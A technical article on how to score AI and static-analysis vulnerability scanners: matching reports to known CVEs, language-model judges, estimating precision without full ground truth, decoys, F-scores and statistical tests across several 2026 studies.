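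Yang and colleagues also ran the agents on the fixed version of each change. If location alone had counted, about three in four of these scans would have been credited with finding a vulnerability that was no longer there. Under the mechanism rule, none were. This is strong evidence against relying on location alone, at least for code changes, where the agent already has the relevant files.

HoF-Bench uses a similar rule to test whether a scanner can rediscover a specific vulnerability. Simecek, Babayeva and colleagues (2026), in *HoF-Bench*, collected 95 public CVEs from eight projects. AISLE, the security company that employed or worked with all of them, had discovered these flaws with its own AI system. A scanner receives the project and the names of between one and seven files to examine, but no description of the flaw. Its report must match the CVE in four respects:

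- the code path or component
- the root cause
- the condition an attacker controls, or the boundary the attacker crosses
- the security impact

The invented report would probably pass, since it explains that a check is missing, that a visitor controls the file name and that private files are exposed. A report that only warned of "unsafe file handling in load_photo" would fail. A language model compares each report with the CVE and returns one of four verdicts: match, partial match, no match or insufficient evidence. Only a full match counts as finding the flaw. The best detector found 65 of the 95 flaws (68%) over four runs.

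How a study treats partial matches can greatly affect its match count. Simecek and colleagues had the judge score 645 reports that their scanner's own review stage had discarded. The judge found 70 full matches and 28 partial ones, so accepting partial matches would have raised the number of matching reports in that group by 40%.

### When a language model is the judge

Reading thousands of explanations by hand takes too long, so most studies that compare mechanisms use a language model as the judge. In the Airbnb study by Khurana and Liman-Tinguiri, the judge is GPT-5.5. It receives the agent's findings and the ticket that describes the flaw, which the agent does not receive. It judges whether a developer who acted on the findings would have substantially mitigated the flaw, answering yes, no or unknown, and only a yes counts as finding the flaw.

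Asking whether a report's recommended change would remove the known vulnerability is more practical than asking whether the mechanisms match, but the two questions can have different answers. A report might call load_photo badly organised and recommend looking up photos by number instead of by file name. That change would remove the path traversal flaw even though the report never mentioned it.

Judges make mistakes, and these limit how accurate a recall figure can be:

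measured recall = true recall × share of real matches accepted + (1 − true recall) × share of misses wrongly accepted

Suppose a tool finds 60% of the flaws, and the judge accepts 95% of its real matches and 5% of its misses. The measured recall is 0.60 × 0.95 + 0.40 × 0.05 = 59%. A perfect tool would score only 95%. Errors that affect all tools equally have little effect on a ranking, but a judge may reject more of one tool's real matches because of how its reports are written. If a second tool also found 60% of the flaws but the judge accepted only 85% of its real matches, it would score 53%.

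Something similar could have happened at Airbnb. One service let callers skip an authorisation check. Claude Sonnet 4.6 described this as unconventional coding, while GPT-5.5 explained that anyone could use it to trigger a privileged operation. Khurana and Liman-Tinguiri haven't tested whether their judge treats such styles consistently or measured whether GPT-5.5 favours its own findings.

The "unknown" verdicts show how much could depend on the judge. On the 40 pull requests, GPT-5.5 received 21 "yes" verdicts and one "unknown", while Sonnet 4.6 received 13 "yes" and seven "unknown". If every "unknown" counted as a find, GPT-5.5's lead would shrink from 20 percentage points to five.

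In *LLM-based Code Auditing by Inferring and Evaluating Developer Assumptions*, Liu and Böhme (2026) chose a judge from a different model family than the tools it scored and manually checked every match it accepted. The manual check removes wrongly accepted matches but doesn't recover wrongly rejected ones, so the reported recall is more likely to be too low than too high. In a separate check, the judge agreed with people in 48 of 50 cases, and in the other two it wrongly rejected a match.

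Yang and colleagues used Claude Opus 5.5 as the judge. It had to write down three to six conditions that distinguish the listed flaw from similar ones before comparing them with the agent's findings. It then had to confirm that the flaw was present in the code under review. A second judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, agreed with 96.9% of its verdicts on 2,143 reports. Because both judges could be wrong, the researchers also checked samples by hand. They supported the shared verdict in all 25 agreements they checked and sided with Opus in 21 of 25 disagreements. Opus was also one of the models under test, but using it as the judge instead of Sonnet gave it a net gain of only one find.

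### An input that fails only before the fix

Running the program can often settle whether a report has found the known vulnerability. The tool supplies an input, and the researchers run it on the vulnerable build and the fixed build. They need both because an input that crashes the vulnerable build may have triggered a different flaw. If the input still causes the same failure in the fixed build, it doesn't demonstrate the known vulnerability.

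Yang and colleagues used a stricter test to check their test cases. They ran the same input on the code before the flaw was introduced, after it was introduced and after it was repaired. The input had to cause the failure only in the flawed version, and for memory errors the sanitiser's output had to match the known cause. Timeouts and unrelated crashes didn't count. Researchers could score a tool's inputs in the same way, as long as the repaired version has no other changes that might stop the failure.

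This rule doesn't suit every flaw or tool. Automatic checks, mostly of this kind, settled 217 of the 265 cases, but people had to decide the other 48. Some of those involved race conditions, in which the failure depends on the timing of two operations. Static analysers such as CodeQL and Semgrep don't produce inputs, so they would score zero even if they pointed to the exact line and described the flaw correctly.

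### Duplicates and shared credit

A tool may report the same flaw several times, for example once in load_photo and once in the request handler that calls it. For recall, the flaw counts once. Precision depends on how researchers count the repeats. Suppose a tool files ten reports, of which three describe one real flaw and seven are wrong. Its precision is 30% if all three count as correct, 10% if the two repeats count as errors, and 12.5% if researchers first merge the three into one. Merging is usually the fairest choice, since a developer has only one problem to fix.

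Duplicates are sometimes rare. Liu and Böhme's detector, Creed, reported 310 problems while searching for 50 known flaws, and only eight were duplicates. Duplicates matter more when a tool runs several times, because each run can report the same flaw again. Simecek and colleagues therefore group reports of the same issue across all four runs of a model. They use simple similarity rules for the clear cases and a language model for the rest.

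Conversely, one report can cover several listed vulnerabilities, for instance when two paths end at the same unsafe line. In their main results, Tal and colleagues counted each report for only one vulnerability. When they counted a report for every vulnerability it covered, the score of Claude Code with Opus 5 rose from 85 to 89, matching Snyk Code's unchanged score. The number of vulnerabilities that only Snyk Code found fell from ten to five.

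A report that identifies both paths deserves credit for both. But a vague one, such as "this application doesn't check file names", shouldn't count for every path traversal flaw in the project. Researchers can prevent this by requiring a report to identify each flaw it gets credit for.

Evaluators also have to decide how many reports to consider. In most studies, a tool gets credit if any of its reports matches the known vulnerability, so a longer list gives it more chances. Liu and Böhme compared Creed with a general security prompt on the same model, with extended reasoning on. Creed had higher recall when all reports counted (78% to 68%), but lower recall when only the first report on each function counted (46% to 54%).

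### Choosing a strict and a lenient rule in advance

No single rule suits every purpose, so researchers should publish two scores. The strict rule would require a report to describe the listed mechanism or supply an input that makes only the vulnerable build fail. The lenient rule would require only the right weakness type and the right file. The invented report would pass both. The report about symbolic links would pass only the lenient rule, which is reasonable for a report that leads a developer to the right code for the wrong reason.

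The second score takes little extra work, because researchers can apply both rules to the same saved reports. They should choose the rules, including how to treat duplicates and partial matches, before they see any results. Otherwise they could decide which tool wins by choosing the rule that favors it. In Snyk's data on two models in Codex Security, Luna leads Sol 45 to 34 with a two-line margin, but Sol leads 71 to 61 with a ten-line margin.

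They should also check in advance that every tool's output contains what the rules require. DeepSec lists files and lines but doesn't label the entry point or the dangerous operation, so Tal and colleagues gave it credit if it reported any one location on the recorded path. They left it out of the main ranking because this test was easier.

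## How can precision be measured when nobody knows all the vulnerabilities?

A report that matches no listed vulnerability may be a false alarm or a new discovery, and a tool's measured precision can depend heavily on which one the researchers assume.

In the January study, Codex filed 60 reports about null pointers in the C and C++ test set, and 22 of them matched a known flaw. Li and colleagues counted the other 38 as false, which gives a precision of 36.7%. If all 38 were real, precision would be 100%. The list of known flaws can't narrow that range. Li and colleagues acknowledge that some unmatched reports may be genuine, but expected many to be false because the tools generally had high false-alarm rates.

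Counting every report that doesn't match a listed flaw as false penalises the tools that discover the most. The June study by Hou and colleagues lets us see how large this penalty is, because they also confirmed flaws that weren't on their list.

| Tool | Vulnerabilities claimed | On the list | Precision if all other claims count as false | Precision after rerunning the inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
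| Revelio | 175 | 69 | 39% | 100% |
| Claude Code | 107 | 53 | 50% | 51% |
| Codex | 97 | 39 | 40% | 40% |
| Sorcar | 43 | 31 | 72% | 72% |

Revelio would have had the lowest precision of the four tools if the team had scored it against the list alone, but it had the highest once the team counted the 106 other flaws they had confirmed.

The problem is worse when a tool looks for many types of weakness but each project has only one listed flaw. In *An Empirical Analysis of CodeQL False Positives and Query Refinements*, Sajadi, Dutta and Chatterjee (2026) ran 124 CodeQL queries on 167 vulnerable versions of Java projects. They initially labelled an alert as false unless its path went through the code involved in that version's CVE. The ten queries with the most alerts labelled false produced 19,456 of them, and 60% of these warned about log injection, in which an attacker writes misleading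 text into a program's log. If a project's CVE concerns path traversal, a log-injection alert elsewhere in the project counts as false even if it is correct.

### Checking a sample of the unmatched reports

The simplest remedy is to have people check some of the unmatched reports. Suppose, as an invented example, that reviewers pick 20 of Codex's 38 unmatched reports at random and judge eight of them real. They can then estimate precision for all 60 reports:

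estimated precision = (matched + unmatched × share of the sample that is real) / all reports

= (22 + 38 × 8/20) / 60 = 62%

The check shows that at least 30 reports are real and at least 12 are false, so precision must lie between 50% and 80%. A 95% confidence interval would be narrower, from about 52% to 72%, but it is valid only if the reviewers choose the sample at random. If they start with the reports that look most convincing, the estimate will be too high. Reviewers should also not know which tool wrote each report, and they should be able to mark a report as undecided.

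Li and colleagues needed far more judgements for the 24 current projects. They took up to 300 reports from each tool on each project, 6,442 in total, and had Codex read each report along with the project's code. Codex labelled 5,896 of them false and 546 real. People checked 621 of the reports by hand, including up to five of each label for each tool and project, and agreed with Codex on 94.36%.

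That check covered more than a third of the reports labelled real but only about 7% of those labelled false. After adjusting for this, Li and colleagues estimate that 98.16% of all the labels are correct, which leaves about 119 wrong. Even if all those errors were in the same direction, between 90% and 93% of the reports would still be false. The finding that most reports were false therefore holds if the human reviewers were right.

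The result for Codex needs more care because Codex also judged its own reports, and a model might accept its own mistaken reasoning a second time. The manual check offers some protection. Codex never had more than five reports of either label on a project, so the sampling rule should have covered all 44 of its reports. But the 94.36% figure combines all the tools, so we can't tell from it how often people disagreed with Codex about its own reports.

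Codex's false discovery rate of 9.09% on C and C++ is also based on only 22 reports. Two were false, both in the Linux kernel's memory-management code. If reviewers relabeled one more report as false, the rate would rise to 13.6%. Treating the 22 as a random sample of what Codex would report on similar code gives a 95% interval of roughly 3% to 28%. Claude Code's rate was 74%, based on 54 reports, so Codex's reports were clearly more reliable, but 9% is only a rough estimate of the false alarm rate in its future scans.

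Codex also found more real flaws in total. By these labels, 35 of its 44 reports were real, compared with 28 of Claude Code's 131. Codex ran about 32 commands or other tool calls per report, and Claude Code ran about 21. Li and colleagues suggest that Codex's reports were more reliable because it put more work into each one.

The cap of 300 reports also makes the results depend on how projects are weighted. CodeQL filed 6,774 reports on the C and C++ projects, of which 6,345 were about null pointers in gpac, a multimedia project. Codex labelled 300 of the gpac reports, and 76% of them were false. Li and colleagues pooled all the labelled reports, which gave CodeQL a false discovery rate of 86%. Weighting each project by its full number of reports lowers that to 77%, because gpac then counts for much more. CodeQL's rate is therefore either 12 or 3 percentage points higher than Claude Code's,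 so a paper should state which weighting it uses.

Precision also depends on what reviewers count as a vulnerability. If 24% of the reports on gpac were correct, CodeQL found about 1,500 null-pointer vulnerabilities in that one project. Reviewers need to decide in advance whether an unchecked pointer is a vulnerability or an ordinary bug, because that decision alone could change the precision of every tool that looks for unchecked pointers.

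Reviewers can also make the same mistakes as the tools. Claude Code reported a memory leak in create_cache, a Linux kernel function that can return early without releasing the memory it has reserved. There is no leak, because the function that calls create_cache releases the memory if create_cache fails. A reviewer who read only create_cache would have confirmed the report. Li and colleagues attribute 861 of the 5,896 false alarms to missing context of this sort. A model that labels reports will repeat the error unless it examines more of the code than the tool did.

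### Confirming reports by running the program

Researchers can avoid many of these judgements by requiring tools to prove their claims, as Revelio does with its sanitiser check. The required second run catches cases where the model misread a log or presented an old crash as new.

When Hou and colleagues applied the same test to the coding agents, 49% of Claude Code's claims, 60% of Codex's and 28% of Sorcar's failed. They call these claims invalid, but a claim can fail either because the code was safe or because the input didn't reproduce the problem. For example, an agent may correctly identify a missing length check in an image library but fail the test because the file it built doesn't get past the library's earlier checks.

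Claude Code's precision in the ordinary sense could therefore be anywhere from 51% to 100%. Someone would have to read the 52 rejected claims to find out. The 49% is still useful to a developer because it is the share of the agent's claims that came without working proof.

Sanitisers work well for memory errors because reading past the end of a block of memory is wrong in any program. Access-control flaws depend on each program's own rules. In the Lunary case from BountyBench, the server deleted another user's project without raising an error. The deletion was wrong only because it broke a rule about who may delete what, and a tool can't recognise the flaw without that rule. BountyBench has a program that checks for the deletion, but it could be written only because the flaw was already known. Hou and colleagues accordingly limit their conclusions to memory errors in C and C++ that a sanitiser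 can detect.

Even some flaws in C and C++ don't trigger a sanitiser. Yang and colleagues describe a change to Firefox that let one part of the program write to a piece of text while another part might be reading it. AddressSanitizer, a widely used sanitiser, reported no error when they ran the affected code, so they had to compare the source code with the later fix to establish the flaw. In FreeType, a font library, a debugger showed the program using a position outside the valid range for a character. AddressSanitizer reported nothing because an older version of the library had reserved more memory than it needed, and the access stayed inside the reserved block. A study that required sanitiser errors would have counted correct reports of both flaws as invalid.

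A sanitiser error also doesn't prove that a bug matters for security. When Hou and colleagues scanned seven current projects with Revelio, they reported 19 vulnerabilities to the maintainers. They reported another 16 findings as ordinary bugs because a null-pointer crash usually has little security impact. Maintainers fixed ten of the 19 within about two weeks, and three projects hadn't yet responded about the others. Revelio's false discovery rate of zero means its findings were reproducible, but a security team that counts only vulnerabilities that maintainers accept might get a higher rate.

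### Testing tools on repaired code

When a tool is run on the patched version of vulnerable code, researchers know that any report of the repaired flaw is false. A tool that reports the same flaw before and after the repair probably hasn't identified what made the code dangerous.

Rajan (2026), in *Recall Without Discrimination*, applied this test to MultiVer, a detector with four language-model agents that flags a function if any agent judges it vulnerable. An earlier version of the paper had reported a recall of 82.7%, but it had tested only vulnerable code, so the result did not show whether MultiVer could distinguish vulnerable functions from fixed ones. The new test used 100 vulnerable Python functions and 102 fixed ones, which formed 100 pairs. MultiVer flagged 85.0% of the fixed functions, slightly more than the share of vulnerable functions it flagged, and judged both functions correctly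 in only 2.0% of the pairs.

Rajan also tried seven models as single agents. Only Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 did clearly better than chance, and their answers often cited the CVE or its fix. Their success may therefore come partly from memory.

The same weakness appears in a much larger test. *A Function-Level Vulnerability Score Measures Flag Rate More Than the Model* (Cichoń and Dmitruk, 2026) tested 68 models on 1,000 pairs of C and C++ functions. The models saw each function on its own and had to call it vulnerable or not. The table gives results for seven of the models.

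| Model | Vulnerable version flagged | Repaired version flagged | Difference in points | Both versions judged correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 93.0% | 83.8% | 9.2 | 11.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 84.3% | 71.7% | 12.6 | 17.3% |
| Grok 4.3 | 78.4% | 56.7% | 21.7 | 25.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 75.6% | 73.0% | 2.6 | 8.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 71.0% | 55.2% | 15.8 | 17.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 65.0% | 55.5% | 9.5 | 20.7% |
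| Qwen3-Coder | 51.3% | 44.5% | 6.8 | 10.2% |

GPT-5.2 has the highest recall but also flags 83.8% of the repaired functions. It has the highest F1 of the seven because frequent alarms raise F1 when half the functions are vulnerable.

The last column can also mislead, because deciding by coin toss would give correct answers for both versions in 25% of pairs, a higher share than 65 of the 68 models achieved. But coin tosses would also give wrong answers for both versions in 25% of pairs, while Claude Opus 4.8 did so in only 1.9%. The difference column subtracts the pairs with two wrong answers from the pairs with two right ones, which would give zero for coin tosses. For 37 of the 68 models, the difference was too small to distinguish from zero.

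Most of the models gave the vulnerable and repaired versions the same answer more often than chance would predict. Cichoń and Dmitruk conclude that the verdicts depend mainly on the text the two versions share. This is a serious problem for a detector, because the versions differ only in the repair.

Models do better when they only have to choose which of two versions is vulnerable. When Rajan showed three Claude 5.5 models the vulnerable and repaired versions side by side, they picked the vulnerable one 89% to 96% of the time. However, always picking the shorter version would have been right 82% of the time, since repairs tend to add code. *PatchCon* (2026) similarly checks whether a detector rates the vulnerable version as more likely to be vulnerable than the repaired one. These comparisons can show whether a model detects the repair, but a developer who scans a project has only one version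 of the code and needs to know whether that version is vulnerable.

As in the older datasets, a single function in these tests often doesn't contain enough information to decide whether it is safe. A yes-or-no answer also doesn't identify the suspected flaw, so some alarms on repaired functions may be correct because the functions contain other flaws.

### Repaired changes in a full repository

Yang and colleagues' study of 265 code changes avoids both limitations by giving agents the whole repository and asking for explanations. Each case starts with a real change that introduced a vulnerability, which developers fixed between January 2025 and June 2026. The fixed version of each case is the same change with that repair added. The agent receives the change, its commit message and the repository's code, but no Git history or description of the flaw.

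Repairs can fail, so the companions needed checking too. SQLite's developers once tried to stop the program from reading past the end of a damaged zip file. Their new check allowed for a 30-byte header where the program needed 46 bytes, and the same file still triggered the flaw. A benchmark that treated this repair as successful would have counted correct reports of the mistake as false positives. Yang and colleagues used the failed repair as a flawed change and built the companion from the later correction.

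| Model | Flaws found (of 265) | Reports per flawed change | Reports per repaired change | Repaired changes with at least one report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.6 | 207 (78.1%) | 3.1 | 3.0 | 92.5% |
| GPT-6 sol | 202 (76.2%) | 3.1 | 2.7 | 82.6% |
| GLM 5.3 | 198 (74.7%) | 3.6 | 3.4 | 97.4% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 196 (74.0%) | 2.6 | 2.2 | 85.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 157 (59.2%) | 2.2 | 2.1 | 92.8% |
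| GPT-5.6 sol | 148 (55.8%) | 1.7 | 1.2 | 59.6% |
| GPT-6 luna | 147 (55.5%) | 1.6 | 1.2 | 63.4% |
| MiniMax M3 | 86 (32.5%) | 2.2 | 2.4 | 75.8% |

The top four models are too close to rank. Together, the eight models found 242 of the flaws and missed 23. Recall averaged 73.1% for memory errors but only 51.5% for logic errors, many of which a sanitiser couldn't have confirmed either.

As mentioned earlier, the judge credited no finds on the repaired changes. That looks like a false-alarm rate of zero, but it follows from the scoring rule. The judge credits a report only if two things are true:

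credited find = the report describes the listed flaw AND the flaw is present in the code

After a successful repair, the second condition is always false, so an agent could repeat its earlier report word for word and still get the verdict "not found". Yang and colleagues acknowledge this and say the verdicts measure neither false alarms nor precision. To measure false alarms, a judge would have to answer the first question separately for each repaired change.

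Agents still filed at least one report on 60% to 97% of the repaired changes, usually about a file involved in the original flaw. Some of those reports describe a different problem from the original flaw. In OpenSSL, an encryption library, the original flaw let an attacker supply a value too long for the memory set aside for it, and the repair rejects such values. GLM 5.3 then reported that a value that was too short would leave some of the memory unset. Yang and colleagues didn't check whether this was true.

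The agents seem to have responded to the repairs. When an agent's only report on a flawed change had been correct, it filed nothing on the repaired version 44% of the time, compared with 16% when its only report had been wrong. Seven of the eight models also filed fewer reports after the repair, with drops ranging from 4% for Grok 4.6 to 31% for GPT-5.6 sol. The comparison is imperfect because the agents saw the repaired change in a later version of the project that also contained unrelated edits.

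The missing precision figures matter most for two security products in the study. Codex Security, running GPT-5.6 sol, found 47.5% of the flaws, compared with 55.8% for ordinary Codex on the same model, but it also filed fewer reports. On the 260 changes that Anthropic's Defending Code harness completed, it found 81.5% of the flaws with Claude Opus 5.5, while Claude Code found 73.8% with the same model. The harness also filed 8.4 reports per change, compared with 2.5 for Claude Code. We can't tell from the study whether the extra reports were valuable discoveries or wasted work for developers.

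### Safe code that looks dangerous

Researchers can also test for false alarms with decoys, code that resembles a vulnerability but is known to be safe. For example, a decoy might open a file that a visitor names, but only after checking that the file is inside the permitted folder. A report of path traversal there is a false alarm, so nobody has to review it. The RealVuln benchmark and the security company Fluid Attacks both test tools with decoys.

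The result is the share of decoys that a tool flags, which is a false-positive rate in the statistical sense. It can't be turned into a precision figure for real projects, because the testers decide how many decoys to include. Suppose a test contains 50 flaws and 50 decoys, and a tool flags 40 of the flaws and 10 of the decoys. Its precision is 40/50, or 80%. With 500 decoys, the tool would flag 100 of them at the same rate, and its precision would be 40/140, or 29%. Tests that pair each vulnerable piece of code with its repaired version have the same problem, because safe places vastly outnumber vulnerable ones in ordinary code.

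Decoys also have to resemble the code that causes false alarms in practice. Sajadi and colleagues reviewed 500 of CodeQL's false alarms by hand and sorted them by cause.

| Why CodeQL's alarm was false | Share | What a decoy would need |
|---|---|---|
| The code already checks or limits the value | 36.6% | An effective check, perhaps in another function |
| The code runs where an attack isn't realistic | 29.4% | A setting such as test code or a build tool |
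| The value comes from someone the program trusts | 27.6% | Information about who controls the value |
| CodeQL misjudged how the program uses locks | 5.0% | Several operations that run at the same time |
| The operation isn't dangerous as used | 1.4% | A harmless use of a suspicious function |

A typical decoy, which has a dangerous-looking call with a check just above it, represents only part of the first row. More than half of the false alarms depended on where the code runs or who controls its input, and a short planted example can't easily reproduce either. The shares are only a rough guide for designing decoys, because Sajadi and colleagues reviewed 50 alarms from each of ten queries. Log injection therefore makes up 10% of their sample but 60% of the alerts.

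Language models also make mistakes that a designer of decoys would be unlikely to think of. In one of Li and colleagues' examples, a model reported a null-pointer flaw because it assumed that a variable named "new" pointed to newly reserved memory. In the text editor Vim, a model combined two functions that have the same name but never run in the same build, one for Windows and the other for the Haiku operating system. Decoys can't measure such errors elsewhere in a project, because alarms outside the decoys still need review.

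Vendors can also tune their tools to published decoys. Sajadi and colleagues rewrote CodeQL's queries to suppress the patterns they had seen in their 500 false alarms. The new queries removed 81.8% of those alarms, but only 15.8% of all the paths and locations that the ten original queries had reported. They also missed one of the eight correct findings. A vendor that tuned its tool to public decoys could likewise score much better on the test while its customers noticed little difference.

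## Which score should rank the tools, and when is a gap real?

In the January study, Codex and Claude Code both searched Java projects for 49 known path traversal flaws. Codex filed 63 reports and found 37 of the flaws. Claude Code filed 118 and found 44. Codex had better precision, 59% to 37%, and Claude Code had better recall, 90% to 76%. A leaderboard ranks each tool by a single number, so which agent comes first depends on the formula used to combine precision and recall.

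### What an F-score assumes

F1 is the F-score with equal weights. The general formula has a setting, beta (β), that shifts the balance between precision and recall:

Fβ = (1 + β²) × precision × recall / (β² × precision + recall)

A beta above 1 favours recall, and a beta below 1 favours precision. The same formula written in counts shows what beta assumes about mistakes:

Fβ = (1 + β²) × finds / ((1 + β²) × finds + β² × misses + false alarms)

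The Fβ score counts a miss β² times as much as a false alarm. F1 weights them equally, F2 counts a miss as four false alarms, and F3 counts it as nine.

| Score | Weight of a miss | Codex | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | 1 false alarm | 0.66 | 0.53 |
| F2 | 4 false alarms | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| F3 | 9 false alarms | 0.73 | 0.79 |

The two agents tie at a beta of about 2.2 (β² = 4.65), where 37 / (49β² + 63) = 44 / (49β² + 118). Codex scores higher below that beta, and Claude Code scores higher above it. Researchers who choose beta after seeing the results can therefore choose the winner. F3, which the RealVuln benchmark uses, would rank these agents in the opposite order from F1.

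Both scores also count every unmatched report as a false positive. If 18 of Claude Code's 74 unmatched reports were real and none of Codex's were, Claude Code would lead even on F1.

*DeepsecBench* (Ubl and Dodds, 2026) runs the scanner DeepSec with different models on 50 files that contain 231 known flaws. Ubl and Dodds use F2 (a beta of 2) because missed vulnerabilities stay unfixed, while false positives don't make the code less secure. However, false positives still take up the time of the people who have to fix the code.

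F1 would rank all 25 of their configurations in the same order as F2, because precision is much higher than recall almost everywhere and recall therefore determines the ranking. A smaller beta, such as 0.5, would change the order. Claude Opus 5 at medium effort has 24.7% recall and 70.5% precision, while GPT-5.6 Sol at medium effort has 21.2% recall and 94.3% precision. Opus 5 is ahead on F1 and F2, but Sol is ahead on F0.5, by 0.56 to 0.51.

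An F-score also doesn't show whether a tool's errors are mostly missed vulnerabilities or false alarms. In Semgrep's *GLM-5.3 delivers Opus 4.8-level cybersecurity results at a fraction of the cost*, precision is roughly 70% to 90% for most models, but recall is 13% to 17% for GLM-5.3 and the versions of Grok 4.6. A tool with 80% precision and 15% recall has an F1 of 0.25, the same as a tool with 15% precision and 80% recall, though the two would suit very different teams. A paper that ranks by F-score should report precision and recall next to it.

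### Limited reading time, ranked findings and prices

A team with little time may care about recall at a fixed number of reports, which is the share of flaws it finds in the first 20 or 50 reports it reads. If the team reads 63 path traversal reports, Codex's recall is 76%. A random 63 of Claude Code's 118 reports would contain about 23 or 24 of the 44 flaws it found, for a recall of 48%. Claude Code's recall could be much higher if it listed its most reliable reports first, since all 44 flaws would fit within 63 reports.

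The order of the reports can therefore matter as much as their content. In Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks*, the model Qwen 3.6-plus looked for a known flaw in the networking code of the OpenBSD operating system. It named the correct function in all eight attempts but made it the main finding in only one. Its success rate is 100% if any finding counts and 12.5% if only the main one does.

For a tool that gives each finding a confidence score, researchers can draw a precision-recall curve. They calculate precision and recall for only the most confident findings, then repeat the calculation as they lower the confidence threshold. Suppose a project has 20 known flaws. A tool's top 10 findings might include nine of them (90% precision, 45% recall), its top 20 might include 14 (70% and 70%), and its top 40 might include 17 (43% and 85%). If another tool has a higher curve at every level of recall,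 that tool is better for any team. If the curves cross, the choice depends on how much recall the team needs.

A tool that files one unranked list gives only one point on this graph. The Airbnb agents, for example, are prompted not to report findings with a confidence below 0.7. A different threshold would have produced a different point, so the comparison partly tests how each model interprets a confidence of 0.7.

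The most direct method is to put a price on each mistake:

expected cost = misses × price of a miss + false alarms × price of a false alarm

Li and colleagues spent more than 150 hours examining 355 reports by hand, or about 25 minutes each. At an assumed wage of $100 an hour, checking a false alarm would cost roughly $42. An ordinary check may be faster, because part of their time went into classifying the causes of errors.

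On the path traversal cases, Claude Code missed seven fewer flaws than Codex but raised 48 more false alarms. Checking those 48 would cost about $2,000, or $290 for each additional flaw found. Ignoring the cost of the scans, Claude Code is the better choice if a missed flaw costs more than $290 on average. A missed flaw almost certainly costs more than that on a bank's website, but it may not on an internal tool with no sensitive data.

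This break-even point is about 6.9 false alarms per miss, but the F-scores tie at 4.65. The two numbers differ because the F-score divides by a total that includes the real vulnerabilities the tool found. Beta therefore doesn't measure how much worse a miss is than a false alarm, and a team that knows that ratio should use it directly.

The break-even point also depends on the code. On the three current Java projects that Li and colleagues scanned for path traversal, Codex filed seven reports, two of them false, and Claude Code filed eight, four of them false. Codex had more correct reports and fewer false ones, so it was better there however the two are weighted, but 15 reports in total are weak evidence.

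### Averaging over weakness types

Path traversal is one of eight weakness types in the January study, and there are two common ways to average results across them. A pooled average treats all the cases as one set, so types with more cases count for more. A macro average is the mean of the results for each type, so every type counts equally.

| | Codex | Claude Code | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled recall | 165 of 265 (62.3%) | 192 of 265 (72.5%) | 10.2 points |
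| Macro recall | 54.2% | 67.4% | 13.2 points |

Claude Code leads either way, but its lead is larger in the macro average because it did much better on two small groups, command injection and code injection. Each of the 11 command injection cases moves the macro average by 1.1 points, compared with 0.25 points for each of the 50 memory leaks.

Pooled and macro scores differ more for precision. CodeQL produced 1,131 reports on the C and C++ cases, 1,110 of them about null pointers. Its pooled precision is 1.3%, but its macro precision is 7.7% because its 21 memory-leak reports, three of them correct, get the same weight as the 1,110 null-pointer reports. CodeQL produced no reports about use of released memory, so its precision for that type is undefined, and researchers have to decide whether to leave the type out or count it as zero.

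A pooled average shows how well a tool performs for a team whose code has the same mix of flaw types as the test set. Few teams can assume this, because the number of cases of each type in a test set usually reflects what the researchers could collect. A team that knows its own mix can weight the results for each type to match, if the paper reports them.

### How wide the intervals are

A tool's recall would change if researchers had collected a different set of flaws. A 95% confidence interval expresses this uncertainty. If researchers repeated the whole test many times with new flaws, about 95% of the intervals they calculated would contain the tool's true recall. For large samples, the interval extends on each side of the measured recall, p, by about

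1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n)

where n is the number of flaws. Because n is under a square root, halving the width takes four times as many flaws. With recall near 50%, the margin is about 15 percentage points for 40 flaws, 6 for 265 and 3 for 1,000.

The main results of the Airbnb study show how wide such intervals are in practice. GPT-5.5 found 57% of the flaws when it reviewed pull requests, with an interval of 42% to 72%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 found 69% when it searched repositories, with an interval of 56% to 81%. These two figures don't form a comparison, since they come from different models doing different tasks. They also come after a revision of the prompts. The results with the original prompts allow a direct comparison:

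| Model | Pull requests (40 flaws) | Repositories (49 flaws) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 52.5% (37.5–67.1%) | 61.2% (47.2–73.6%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 32.5% (20.1–48.0%) | 71.4% (57.6–82.2%) |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 17.5% (8.7–32.0%) | 36.7% (24.7–50.7%) |

Khurana and Liman-Tinguiri calculated a p-value for each of seven comparisons. A p-value is the probability of seeing a gap at least as large as the one observed if the two tools were equally good. By convention, researchers treat a value below 0.05 as evidence of a real difference. But with seven comparisons, at least one p-value could easily fall below 0.05 by luck, so they used a Bonferroni correction, which lowered the threshold to 0.05/7, or about 0.007.

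Of the seven comparisons, only GPT-5.5's lead over Opus 4.7 on pull requests passed, with a p-value of 0.001. The p-value was 0.07 for GPT-5.5's 20-point lead over Sonnet 4.6 on the same task and 0.29 for Sonnet's 10-point lead on repositories. GPT-5.5's improvement from 52% to 57% after the prompt revision had a p-value of 0.65, so there is no good evidence that the revision helped. The seven comparisons leave out Sonnet's lead over Opus 4.7 on repositories, where Sonnet found 35 flaws and Opus found 18. That gap would also have passed, with a p-value of about 0.0006 on the same test.

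Even a gap that chance can't explain may not be a difference in skill. On 12 of the 40 pull requests, Opus 4.7 opened no files and returned an empty list. A prompt that required it to open files first might have closed part of the gap.

VulnGym's hardest cases leave even more room for chance. The best of the nine combinations of model and harness located seven of 31 advisories, or 22.6%. For so few cases, the simple formula above is unreliable, and the Wilson formula works better:

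(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

The winner's interval is 11% to 40%. The runners-up in the test by Ji and colleagues located five of 31, which gives an interval of 7% to 33% and overlaps most of the winner's. The winner's score is also probably too high, because whoever comes first out of nine has usually had some luck.

### Same flaws, same projects

Overlapping intervals are only a rough guide, however, because they don't account for the tools having searched for the same flaws. A paired test does, by setting aside the flaws that both tools found or both missed, since these don't favour either one. If the tools are equally good, each should find about half of the remaining flaws, as in a series of coin tosses.

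Of the 49 path traversal flaws, Claude Code found seven more than Codex. The strength of this evidence depends on how many flaws Codex found and Claude Code missed, which can be from zero to five.

| Only Codex found | Only Claude Code found | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 | 0.016 |
| 2 | 9 | 0.065 |
| 5 | 12 | 0.14 |

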